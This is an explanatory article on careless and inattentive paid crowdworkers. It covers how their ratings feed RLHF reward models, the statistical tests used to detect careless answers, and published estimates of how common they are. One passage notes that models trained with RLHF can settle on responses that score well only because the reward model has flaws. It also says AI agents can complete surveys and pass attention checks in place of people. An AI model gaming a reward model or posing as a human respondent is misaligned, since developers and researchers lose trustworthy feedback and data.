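# Careless and Inattentive Crowdworkers: How Common They Are, Why Their Errors Are Not Random, and What They Do to AI Trained on Human Ratings

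## Paid online raters and how their answers become training data

Crowdworkers are people paid per task through an online platform to answer surveys, label data or rate the output of AI systems. Social scientists use them as research subjects, and AI companies use their judgments to train and test models. The buyer almost never meets the workers and can rarely tell from the answers alone whether a given worker read the question.

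Some paid raters answer carelessly. Ward and Meade (2023), in *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data*, a review of the psychological literature, define careless responding as failing to read the questions or to give them enough attention, so that the data may not reflect what the survey set out to measure. It is also called inattentive responding or insufficient effort responding. Careless answers can produce a wrong average or a false correlation in a survey, and in AI training they can also affect how a model talks to everyone who uses it.

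### Who does the work

Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, was the best-known marketplace for two decades. It offered small jobs, such as labelling data, transcribing audio and answering surveys, for a few cents each. Amazon's documentation listed a workforce of more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, but according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), Amazon never said how many of them were still active. Buyers paid only for work they accepted and had 30 days to reject it. Under the policy in Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), any work they left unreviewed was approved automatically, so a careless answer that nobody checked earned as much as a careful one.

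Amazon closed the marketplace for good on 30 September 2026 and gave no reason beyond "an assessment". Much of what is known about careless crowdworkers comes from studies of this one platform.

Many of the workers depended on the money. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes turning to the platform in 2015 after a serious illness and relying on it as a full-time job, alongside single parents, caregivers and people with disabilities who faced barriers to ordinary employment. Workers paid a few cents a task earn more by going faster, which gives them a strong incentive not to read carefully.

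Other suppliers had been taking over the work for years. Prolific and CloudResearch Connect are marketplaces where researchers find study participants, and Prolific now also recruits people to train AI models. Survey panels are standing lists of people who have agreed to fill in questionnaires for cash or points.

Most paid rating for AI labs now goes through data-labelling firms, which recruit contractors and sell their judgments. The larger ones include Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Scale AI. Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for lawyers, bankers and programmers, while the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* found a median of $15 an hour among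 160 US data workers. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The sample is small and was gathered by a union with an interest in the findings, but it suggests that some hasty rating comes from the way the job is set up and would persist with more conscientious workers.

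### Five sources of the same answer

Suppose a rater is asked to pick the better of two chatbot answers to a tenant's question about a deposit, and the returned file records "B". That "B" could have at least five different causes.

- A careless person glanced at the two answers and clicked the one that looked more thorough.
- A dishonest person may have read every word, but got into the study by claiming to be a lawyer, or is working a third account under a third name.
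- An AI-assisted person pasted both answers into a chatbot and clicked whichever it recommended.
- An automated respondent, meaning a script or an AI agent, completed the task with no person answering at all.
- An attentive person read both answers and honestly preferred B, though the next attentive person may just as honestly prefer A. Or the person read both, had no view, and clicked because the form required a click.

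Careless answers, lies and chatbot-written answers need different remedies. An attention check (a question with a known correct answer, inserted to catch people who are not reading) may expose a careless rater, but it won't catch a liar who reads everything, and a chatbot may well pass it. Throwing out everyone who disagrees with the majority would remove some careless raters, but also every attentive rater who holds a minority view.

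The categories also overlap. A contractor who uses a chatbot against the rules is both AI-assisted and dishonest. The same person can also be careless at some times and careful at others. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which proposes a way to audit rating data, starts from the idea that the same rater may judge differently under different working conditions. If so, it makes more sense to call answers careless than people, though "careless people" is hard to avoid.

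Attentive people who disagree are the easiest to misclassify as careless. Dataset builders traditionally assumed that each item had one correct label and treated disagreement as noise. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection across Arabic dialects, describes how that view was challenged. One challenge came from Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who studied judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. People kept disagreeing as more ratings came in, and noise alone could not explain it.

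Some people answer questions even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, their answers correlated so weakly that many respondents seemed to have no stable attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes, and expect them when raters judge things like political neutrality or emotional support, but much less when one response is plainly better than the other. They also note that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, so even careful raters may be answering different questions.

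Disagreement with other raters may not be even a rough sign of skimming. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to follow what people read before they chose between two responses, and found no association between reading less of a response and disagreeing more with other raters. This is only one dataset, but it casts doubt on using agreement as a stand-in for attention.

### From a click to a score

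AI developers collect much of their rating data as preference comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They do this because people can reliably say which of two answers is better even when they could not write it themselves, as Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on this kind of training. The form of the comparison matters. An early Anthropic interface had an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so a rater with no preference still had to favor one response, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena let raters declare a tie. Almost all developers then keep only a record of which response won.

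To turn wins into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Response A has a score rA, response B has a score rB, and the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%.

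Developers use the formula in reverse, starting with the raters' choices and finding the scores that make those choices most probable. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1. Each vote pushes the gap up or down with a force proportional to how improbable the formula made that vote. At a gap of 1, a vote for A pushes it up with a force of 0.27 and a vote for B pushes it down with a force of 0.73, so 73 votes for A balance 27 for B. A vote cast without reading has the same force as the same vote cast after ten minutes' thought.

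Human ratings cover only some responses, so developers use them to train a reward model, a model that predicts which response people would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, describes the usual construction. The developer takes an existing language model and replaces its final output layer with one that produces a single number. Training then adjusts the whole model until the numbers fit the raters' choices. The reward model can then score any response to any prompt.

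The ratings now begin to shape the model being trained. It writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the kinds of response that scored well more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Without it, training can settle on responses that score well only because the reward model has flaws. Raters never see most of the responses scored at this stage, so any mistakes the reward model learned from their comparisons affect training without further input from them.

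Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. This method uses the same formula, so bad comparisons affect this training too.

### What human ratings are still for in 2026

Human comparisons are less central to training than they used to be. Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace the shift in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. People supplied the data for two of InstructGPT's three training steps: demonstrations to imitate and comparisons for the reward model. By late 2024 an open recipe, Tülu 3, had added a stage of verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, such as whether a maths answer is right. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made verifiable rewards the main part of training for its R1 model. AI feedback, in which one model judges another's responses, has also replaced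 some human comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, lists human annotators, expert raters, AI feedback and task verifiers as possible sources of preference labels, and adds that the choice of source determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

People now mostly rate what a program cannot check, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, and many requests to chatbots have none. According to the textbook, even reasoning models trained heavily on verifiable rewards still use large amounts of RLHF. Developers also need human ratings to test whether an AI judge agrees with people, and that test depends on the raters reading what they rate.

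By Lambert's account, a typical contract for human data runs to about $500,000, and the buyer throws out much of the first batches while the two sides work out what they want. Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to businesses. Very few developers publish their human comparisons along with the method they used to collect them. NVIDIA, with its HelpSteer datasets, is one of the exceptions. Outsiders therefore cannot inspect most of the ratings behind the leading models.

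### The assumption that carelessness averages out

Collecting more ratings would offset careless answers if their errors were random, meaning independent of the content and of each other, because such errors tend to cancel in large samples. Ghafouri and colleagues find that standard RLHF practice relies on a similar assumption, that pooling raters who disagree recovers the true signal. They accept that this works reasonably well when raters understand the question the same way, hold stable views, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views.

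If careless raters answered at random, a larger sample would shrink the noise they add. Suppose 1,000 people compare responses A and B. Of these, 800 read both, and 60% of the readers, 480 people, prefer A. The other 200 flip a coin. On average 100 of them land on A, which brings A to 580 votes out of 1,000. About 95% of the time, 200 fair flips give between 86 and 114 heads, so chance typically moves A's share by at most 1.4 percentage points either way. With 100,000 people in the same proportions, there are 20,000 flips, and that limit falls to a tenth of its size, about 0.14 points.

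The coin flips lower A's share from the readers' 60% to 58%, and a larger sample won't correct this because one vote in five is still a coin flip. A still wins, though, and a buyer who knows that 20% flipped coins can recover the readers' share exactly by subtracting the 10 points the coin flips contributed and dividing the remaining 48 points by the 80% who read, which gives 60%.

Statisticians can build this kind of carelessness into the Bradley-Terry formula. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the score gap between two responses by a reliability number, β, for each rater. The higher β is, the more closely the rater's choices follow the scores, and at zero the rater has a 50% chance of picking either response, whatever the scores are. This treats carelessness as a matter of degree and lets the fitting procedure give careless raters less weight. But no value of β describes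 a rater who always picks the longer response, whichever one is better.

The arithmetic above assumes that each non-reader flips a separate, fair coin. If the 200 non-readers instead share one coin, as they might if one script ran all 200 accounts, a single flip moves all 200 votes together. A then gets either 680 or 480 votes, and adding more accounts to the script adds no new flips. If each of the 200 decides alone but clicks the longer response, and that response is B, A gets 480 votes and loses. Errors that are shared between people or lean in a predictable direction are systematic errors. With 100,000 raters in the longer-response case, A loses by 48,000 to 52,000, and the buyer is much more confident in the wrong winner.

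## How careless responses are detected

To set aside votes from raters who skipped the reading, a buyer has to identify those raters from their answers and perhaps a record of how they entered them. Psychologists developed most of the methods for doing this for questionnaires in which people mark their agreement with dozens of statements, for example on a scale of 1 to 5. Some of these methods carry over easily to ratings of chatbot responses, and others barely do.

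### Questions with a known answer

Attention checks come in two main kinds. An instructed item specifies which option to choose, as in "Please select 'disagree' here". A bogus item is a statement that is false for almost everyone, such as "I have never brushed my teeth". Researchers hide a few of these among the real questions and count how many each person gets wrong.

A careless person can pass a check by luck. Someone clicking at random on a six-point scale has a one in six chance of getting one instructed item right and a one in 36 chance of getting two right. Someone who marks "completely disagree" all the way down passes every bogus item like the toothbrush one. CloudResearch's *Data Quality Solutions* lists yea-saying questions for detecting people with the opposite habit, who agree with everything. A check also tests attention only where it appears, so a person who stops reading two-thirds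 of the way through passes all the earlier ones.

Attentive people sometimes fail checks, too. In research by Curran and Hauser, participants had good reasons for odd answers to all but three of the bogus items. In *Careless responding detection revisited*, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) put those three into a questionnaire for 357 Swiss conscripts, some of whom they had told to answer carelessly. With the threshold set so that 5% of careful people failed, the items caught 47% of the people who were careless throughout and 35% of those who were careless only in the last third. *Detecting inattentive respondents by machine learning* (Ozaki, 2024) also cites research in which some respondents found checks insulting and trusted the researcher less.

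### Speed and repetition

Reading takes time, so very fast answers are suspect. A common rule flags anyone who averages under two seconds per statement. Goldammer, Annen and colleagues (2020), in *Careless responding in questionnaire measures*, tested the rule on 359 conscripts after telling two-thirds of them to answer half the questionnaire carelessly. The rule caught none of this careless group when it used their average time over the whole questionnaire, presumably because the pages they answered properly raised their averages. Applied to one careless page at a time, it caught between 16% and 39% of the group, depending on the page, and wrongly flagged at most 2% of careful people.

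Response times can also help detect careless chatbot ratings. Most people need over two minutes to read two 300-word responses, so a vote after ten seconds suggests carelessness unless one response is obviously broken. A long response time doesn't show that the rater was careful, because a person can open the task, watch television for five minutes and then click.

Researchers look for people who keep clicking the same option by counting each person's longest run of identical answers. A related measure is the standard deviation of a person's answers, which is low if they use only one or two neighboring options. Interpreting either measure requires looking at the questions. If twelve statements in a row praise the same manager, an employee who admires the manager can honestly give all twelve the same answer. A long run is suspicious only when the statements point in different directions or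 cover different subjects, and even then researchers disagree about how long is too long. Ozaki cites one recommendation that ranges from 6 to 14 identical answers.

The run count also misses anyone who zigzags, since the longest run in 1-2-1-2-1-2 is one. Ozaki therefore also counted how often people moved to a neighboring option and checked whether they used only two or three options in total.

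In preference comparisons, a run of clicks on the same side is easier to interpret if the developer randomizes which response appears on the left. The better response should then be on the left about half the time, so an attentive rater would pick the left one every time in only about one in a million sets of 20 comparisons.

### Contradictions and unusual combinations

Another group of tests looks for inconsistent answers. One uses pairs of statements that people tend to answer in opposite ways, such as "I keep my desk tidy" and "I leave a mess behind me". The researcher first searches the data for these pairs, typically those with a correlation below −0.60. For each person, the researcher then lists the answers to the first statement of every pair alongside the answers to the second, and correlates the two lists. The correlation is strongly negative for a careful person and near zero for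 someone who clicks at random.

A similar test compares two halves of a scale, a set of statements that measure the same trait. A personality questionnaire might have twelve statements on extraversion and twelve on each of four other traits. The researcher splits each set of twelve into two halves and averages the person's answers in each half. If the person was reading, a trait with a high average in one half should also have a high average in the other. The correlation across traits measures how well the halves agree. The test needs at least three scales, and its result depends on how the statements are split, so a newer version repeats the calculation over many random splits. In the 2024 experiments by Goldammer and colleagues, the newer version was usually among the best single tests.

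Neither test can detect someone who always clicks the same option, because a correlation can't be calculated without some variation in the answers. For this reason, Goldammer and colleagues could not compute the opposite-pairs score for three of their conscripts. A researcher who drops only people with bad scores would keep all three.

Statistical outlier distance, or Mahalanobis distance, looks for unusual combinations across the whole set of answers. Its formula is

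D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

where x is the list of one person's answers, m is the list of average answers, and S is a table of how much the answers vary and how they vary together. Take two statements whose answers correlate at 0.8, and measure answers in standard deviations from the average. A person who is 1.5 above average on both gets a D² of 2.5. A person who is 1.5 above on one and 1.5 below on the other gets 22.5. Each answer is equally far from average in both cases, but the second combination is much rarer.

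Random clicking produces many rare combinations of answers, so this test detects it well. Someone who always picks the middle option stays close to the average and gets a low score. The test also flags attentive people with unusual views, which makes it a risky filter for raters. If the sample contains many careless people, they distort the averages against which the test compares each person. Ozaki tried to limit this by leaving anyone who had given the same answer to all twelve statements out of the averages.

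### Written answers and records of typing

Researchers can ask people to answer an open-ended question in a sentence or two of their own words, then check for gibberish, text that ignores the question, or the same text from several accounts. Brühlmann, Petralito and colleagues (2020) included an open-ended question among their measures of carelessness in a crowdsourced sample of 394 people. A good answer takes some effort to fake, but it shows only that the person was paying attention while writing it. They may still click through 50 ratings afterwards without thinking. Attentive people with weak English may also write answers that look careless.

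Survey software can also record clicks, keystrokes, scrolling, pasting and switches to another browser tab. These records are harder to fake than answers because people don't usually know what the software collects or what a careful respondent's records would look like. *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* (Schroeders, Schmidt and Gnambs, 2021) cites an experiment in which response times and tab switches detected cheating on a knowledge test better than questions about honesty did. Ozaki describes a study by Gogami and colleagues in which scrolling speed and the number of text deletions on smartphones, combined with other signals, identified about 86% of careless respondents.

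A paste record is more ambiguous, because a paragraph that appears all at once may come from a chatbot or from the person's own draft in a word processor. Someone who retypes a chatbot's answer leaves no paste record. Current AI systems pass most conventional checks, so passing them is no longer good evidence that a person answered, and detecting AI use requires separate tests.

### Different tests catch different people

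To measure how much the choice of test matters, Schroeders and colleagues simulated respondents to a 60-statement questionnaire and made 10% of the respondents careless in one of three ways. The table shows the share of careless respondents each test caught.

| Test | Random clicking | Mostly middle options | Repeating sequence, such as 1-2-3-1-2-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier distance | 100% | 18% | 3% |
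| Agreement between halves | 49% | 50% | 10% |
| Opposite pairs | 11% | 27% | 8% |
| Run of six or more identical answers | 1% | 37% | 20% |
| Variability of answers | 80% | 68% | 76% |

These results overstate how well the variability test would work in practice. Schroeders and colleagues let it flag either unusually high or unusually low variability, whichever worked better, but a researcher with real data would not know which to choose. The opposite-pairs test was at a disadvantage because the questionnaire contained few strongly opposed statements, so the researchers had to accept pairs with a correlation as weak as −0.20.

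Schroeders and colleagues then tried the same tests on 605 real people, 244 of whom had been told to finish quickly without reading carefully. None of the five tests caught more than 19% of the careless group, and they wrongly flagged 6% to 13% of the others. The tests did not repeat their best results from the simulation, such as the 100% for outlier distance on random clickers, and agreement between halves also did much worse than in the Swiss experiments. The researchers suspect that some participants did not follow the instructions, but they also think real carelessness is more erratic than the patterns people simulate.

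Even the two simplest tests, response time and the longest run of identical answers, flag different people. Across Ozaki's surveys, the two measures had a correlation of about −0.03 among computer users and −0.02 among smartphone users, so fast respondents were hardly more likely than slow ones to repeat the same answer.

Combining several tests catches more careless participants but also wrongly flags more careful ones. In the 2020 experiment, Goldammer and colleagues combined five tests, each of which wrongly flagged 5% of careful participants. Together, the tests caught 96% of the careless participants and wrongly flagged 21% of the careful ones. With stricter thresholds, at 1% false alarms per test, the combination caught 75% and wrongly flagged 4%. Most psychology studies that use online surveys do not report more than one check. *Practices in Data-Quality Evaluation*, a review of 3,298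 such articles from 2022, found that 55% reported no quality check and 24% reported only one.

### The dispute over repeated answers

The 2020 experiment also led to a misleading conclusion about tests for repeated answers. Goldammer and colleagues scored each test by the probability that it rates a random careless person as more suspicious than a random careful person. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Outlier distance and agreement between halves both scored 0.94, while the longest run of identical answers scored 0.44 and the variability of a person's answers scored 0.35. They concluded that the last two tests were ineffective.

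Denison and Wiernik (2022), in *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous*, objected that the experiment's instructions made its result almost inevitable. On the careless pages, one group was told to pick any option, whether or not it applied to them. Another was told to give the opposite of their true answer, which requires reading the statement and so isn't careless. Both instructions make answers vary from one statement to the next, and neither would lead many people to choose the same option over and over. Yet Denison and Wiernik cite a study by Johnson in which 3.5% of participants did so throughout the survey. They suggested giving participants a realistic goal instead, such as finishing as fast as possible while appearing careful.

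The 2024 experiments did something similar. Goldammer and colleagues told conscripts to finish the survey quickly without being caught, and in later experiments told Prolific workers to answer without effort and promised to pay them regardless. The longest run now scored between 0.64 and 0.70 for people who were careless throughout, as long as the statements were worded in both directions. It was much weaker for people who were careless only in the last third, and useless when all statements were worded in the same direction. Goldammer and colleagues still advise against using it.

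Denison and Wiernik have the stronger argument, because an overall score doesn't show what a specialized test is good for. Suppose one careless person in ten clicks the same option throughout. The run test ranks all of these people as the most suspicious in the sample but does no better than chance on the other careless people. Its overall score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55, which is barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Yet it has found every person whom the opposite-pairs test cannot score, and running both tests takes almost no extra work.

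Denison and Wiernik also objected that natural carelessness comes from a lack of effort, while participants who follow instructions to be careless are making an effort. This objection still applies to the newer experiments.

### Models that sort respondents

A researcher can also give all the scores to a statistical model instead of setting a threshold for each test. Latent class analysis assumes that the sample contains a few hidden groups and finds the grouping that best explains the scores. It doesn't require examples of known careless people, but the researcher still has to decide how many groups there are and which one to call careless. The results also depend on the model's assumptions. In the 2020 data, a two-group model that assumed equal spread within both groups caught 77% of careless participants and wrongly flagged 2% of careful ones. When Goldammer and colleagues dropped that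 assumption, the model wrongly flagged 18% of careful participants.

Machine-learning models can be trained to detect careless responses from examples already labeled careless or careful. Schroeders and colleagues used gradient boosting, which builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. When the model was tested on simulated random clickers, 90% of its flags were correct. It did much worse on real people, even though it had been trained on participants in the same experiment. In test groups of 180 people, 18 of them careless, it flagged about 11 of the careless people and about 47 careful ones, so roughly four in five flags were wrong. The researchers concluded that such a model could not be applied to other questionnaires and samples.

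Ozaki trained models to detect careless respondents using data from 16 Japanese web surveys, and tested each model on a survey it had not seen. With the careless share set at 10.5%, the version for computer users caught 72% of careless people, and a third of the people it flagged were careless. That is an improvement, but "careless" meant failing at least one of two instructed items. A person who skims everything but notices the instructions counts as attentive in the training data, so the model learns to treat similar people as attentive too. Ozaki acknowledges that the method predicts failure on this kind of check and does not cover every form of inattention.

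### From a flag rate to a prevalence

The share of people a test flags is not the share who were careless. It leaves out the careless people the test missed and includes careful people it flagged by mistake. Correcting for this takes two numbers: sensitivity, the share of careless people the test catches, and specificity, the share of careful people it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share is then

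flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

If a test with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 20% of a sample, the true share of careless people is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or about 23%. In a sample of 1,000, the test catches 162 of the 231 careless people and wrongly flags 38 of the 769 careful ones. If the same test flags 5%, the formula gives zero, because the test would wrongly flag 50 people in a sample of 1,000 careful ones. If it flags 3%, the formula gives about −3%, which is impossible.

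Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that an impossible result can mean the assumed error rates do not apply to the sample. They regard the lack of suitable error rates as perhaps the largest barrier to using the formula. In their example, 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV, and the correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the specificity figure came from only 32 people.

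Studies of carelessness have the same problem, but worse, because sensitivity depends on the kind of carelessness in the sample. In the 2024 experiments, bogus items caught between 35% and 95% of careless participants at a specificity of 95%. Sensitivity was lowest with three items and people who were careless only in the last third, and highest with eight items and people who were careless throughout. If 20% of a sample is flagged, the implied share of careless people is 50% at the lowest sensitivity and 17% at the highest.

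### People, studies and single answers

Even with a perfect test, the rate of carelessness depends on whether researchers count people or answers. Suppose 100 people each answer 50 questions, and 30 of them stop reading for the last ten. Then 30% of the people were careless at some point, but only 300 of the 5,000 answers, or 6%, were careless.

The share of people who are ever careless can be much larger than the share who are careless in any one study. If everyone has a separate 10% chance of being careless in each study, about 65% will have been careless at least once after ten studies. If the same tenth of people are careless every time, the figure stays at 10%. A single study cannot distinguish these cases. Banning careless people works well if they are the same people each time, but would eventually remove most of the workforce if everyone is occasionally careless.

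Reward models learn from individual votes, so the share of careless answers is the most important figure for AI training. It is also the hardest to measure, because tests for contradictions and repetition need many answers from one person. Response times are available for every answer, and *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* (Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) uses them to model survey data as a mixture of attentive and careless answers.

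## How common careless answers from people are

Most published estimates give the share of people who failed some test in a single survey, and they range from almost none to almost all. The broadest estimate comes from *Careless responding in crowdsourced alcohol research* (Jones, Earnest and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis that pooled results from 48 studies of drinking. Researchers in those studies had paid participants through online platforms and reported how many they flagged as careless. The pooled rate was 11.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.6% to 16.5%.

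Other estimates vary in what they measure. Brühlmann and colleagues and *Why don't we care more about carelessness?* (2020) also report the share of people who were careless. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, report the share who gave good data, which requires more than paying attention. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (2026) scores samples on an index. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, looked for contradictory answers on Mechanical Turk ("MTurk") and two rival platforms. The most extreme figure is from Webb and Tangney (2022), and the table gives it as reported by Cuskley and Sulik (2024) in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*.

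| Source | Sample | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | 48 alcohol studies, most of them on Mechanical Turk | Literature from 2011 to 2021 | Whatever checks each study used | 11.7% careless |
| Brühlmann and colleagues | 394 US workers on FigureEight | Published 2020 | Latent profile analysis of eight measures | 45.9% careless |
| *Why don't we care more about carelessness?* | First two of three studies | Published 2020 | Questions embedded in the survey | Signs of carelessness in over a third, then nearly a quarter |
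| Douglas and colleagues | 2,631 people from five sources | Published 2023 | Attention checks, speed, unique location and other criteria | Good data from 26% (Mechanical Turk), 53% (students), 53% (Qualtrics), 62% (CloudResearch) and 68% (Prolific) |
| *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* | 13,053 people in nine samples | June 2022 to November 2023 | Index of attention, effort, honesty, speed and dropout | Average score 0.77; lowest on Lucid and unfiltered Mechanical Turk |
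| Kay | 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk, 100 on Connect, 100 on Prolific | April to November 2024 | 27 pairs of contradictory statements | 26 pairs positively correlated on Mechanical Turk, none on the others |
| Webb and Tangney, as reported by Cuskley and Sulik | 529 people on Mechanical Turk | Published 2022 | Six criteria, including eligibility | 2.6% valid |

These figures all come from surveys, not from people rating AI responses. Those from before 2025 describe the past, not current conditions. Mechanical Turk has closed, although researchers and developers still use data collected there.

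### What went into the 11.7%

The rates in the 48 studies differ far more than chance would explain. The lowest was 0 out of 100 people. The highest, from a panel supplied by the survey company Qualtrics, was 3,581 out of 4,335, or 83%. Jones and colleagues estimate that 99.7% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. The confidence interval of 7.6% to 16.5% describes uncertainty about the average, so a researcher can't assume that a new study's rate will fall within it.

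The average is not very stable either. Leaving out three outliers lowers it to 8.9%, and correcting for studies that seem to be missing from the literature raises it to 18.6%. Another 45 eligible studies reported no check for carelessness, so their rates are unknown. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Pluses and Pitfalls of Online Research* cites a much higher figure from Joel Nadler and colleagues, who found that failed attention checks made 37% of the data from 46 online studies unusable.

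Researchers' rules for excluding people explain part of the spread. One team in the meta-analysis rejected participants only if they failed at least two of four attention checks and finished in under 20 minutes, which excluded 2 of 402 people. Another team combined four attention checks with four tests for missing, nonsensical or inconsistent answers, and flagged 446 of 1,010.

Even similar questions gave very different results. A British study on Prolific asked people when they had last flown to Mars and flagged 4 of 812. Another, also British and on Prolific, asked whether they had ever been to Mars, added one more check, and flagged 118 of 907. The extra check or the different wording might explain the gap, or some people may have been joking.

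All of these are raw flag rates, and the studies mostly lack the error rates needed to correct them.

### Several rates from one survey

Brühlmann and colleagues applied many tests to the same 394 people, and their results show how the threshold affects the rate of carelessness. The tests flagged 6% of participants for long runs of identical answers, 25% for poor written answers, and 27% for careless habits they admitted to. About 59% failed at least one test. On the two attention checks, 35% failed at least one but only 13% failed both, so a researcher could report either number from the same answers.

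Their main estimate, 45.9%, comes from latent profile analysis, a method closely related to latent class analysis. The careless group included everyone who failed either attention check or wrote a poor answer, so the estimate is close to what you would get by counting anyone with a single failure as careless. The written task was also fairly demanding. It asked for at least 50 words in full sentences about a bad experience with an online shop, in a survey that paid $0.60 for about ten minutes.

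There is some evidence that many of these people were paying at least partial attention. In an experiment within the survey, participants saw a mock-up of a shop website that looked either trustworthy or untrustworthy. The trustworthy version scored 0.63 points higher in the full sample and 0.78 points higher without the careless group. If the careless group made up the same share of both conditions, its own gap must have been about 0.45 points, more than half the size of the careful group's. Careless participants could have noticed the difference without reading much, but not without looking at the website.

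The figures in *Why don't we care more about carelessness?* also use a low threshold, counting participants who showed "some evidence" of carelessness. Carelessness seemed more common in its Asian samples than in its North American ones. In its third study, nearly two-thirds of the people who signed up did not meet the advertised requirements. Ineligibility is a different problem from carelessness, but the two may be related, since Jones and colleagues found that studies which removed more ineligible people also flagged more careless ones.

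Douglas and colleagues set a higher bar. To count as high-quality, a participant had to:

- fail no more than one of five attention checks
- take at least three minutes
- leave a sensible comment or none
- vouch for their own data
- have a unique worker ID, and outside the student sample a unique internet address and location

Kay mistakenly cites the remaining 73.6% on Mechanical Turk as an estimate of carelessness. Only 53% of that sample had a unique location, and someone who shares a location with another participant could still have read every question, whether they are running two accounts or just live with another worker.

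The five attention checks alone suggest much less carelessness. On Mechanical Turk, the failure rates for the individual checks were about 1%, 2%, 6%, 11% and 24%. That is roughly 45 failures per 100 people, so at most 22 in 100 can have failed two or more checks. The same calculation for Prolific gives a maximum of fewer than 3 in 100.

The results of a memory question in the same survey suggest the opposite. Participants watched one of three 75-second videos about sustainability and later had to pick its description from a list of three. On Mechanical Turk 52% chose correctly, compared with 83% on Prolific. Guessing would be right a third of the time, so if everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, about 28% of the Mechanical Turk sample and 75% of the Prolific sample knew it. Some of the others may have watched the video and forgotten it, but a person can easily pass an arithmetic check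 and then look at something else while a video plays.

In a later comparison, OConnel and colleagues (2025) found worse data on both platforms. They judged that 10% of 354 Mechanical Turk participants and 43% of 345 Prolific participants had given high-quality data.

### Kay's contradictory statements

Kay used a test that can assess a whole sample without identifying who was careless. Participants rated their agreement with 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". As in the opposite-pairs test, answers to the two statements in a pair should correlate negatively if people are reading them. Kay ran the survey in 2024 with 100 people on Connect, 100 on Prolific and 400 on Mechanical Turk, and paid each person $1.15, or about $8 an hour.

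On Connect and Prolific, all 27 pairs had negative correlations. Kay set a strict threshold for statistical significance because there were so many pairs, and 21 passed it on Connect and 23 on Prolific. Some of the rest may not have been true opposites, since a person can like to play it safe and still find danger exciting.

On Mechanical Turk, 26 of the 27 pairs had significant positive correlations. For "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk", the correlation was 0.46, compared with −0.56 on Connect and −0.48 on Prolific. The exception was "I consider myself a Democrat" and "I consider myself a Republican", with a correlation of 0.09, compared with −0.64 on both other platforms. Kay suspects that the capital letters caught people's attention, or that workers thought their answer might qualify them for future studies.

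Kay attributes the positive correlations to careless people's tendency to stay in one part of the scale, either repeating a single answer or moving between "agree" and "strongly agree". Someone who stays near the top agrees with both statements in a pair, and someone who stays lower down agrees with neither, so the two answers correlate positively across the sample. Purely random clicking would push the correlations toward zero but would not make them positive.

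Kay then removed everyone who had averaged under two seconds per statement, given the same answer to more than half the survey's items in a row, or failed at least two of four instructed items. These filters cut 47% of the sample, but 18 of the 27 pairs still had significant positive correlations.

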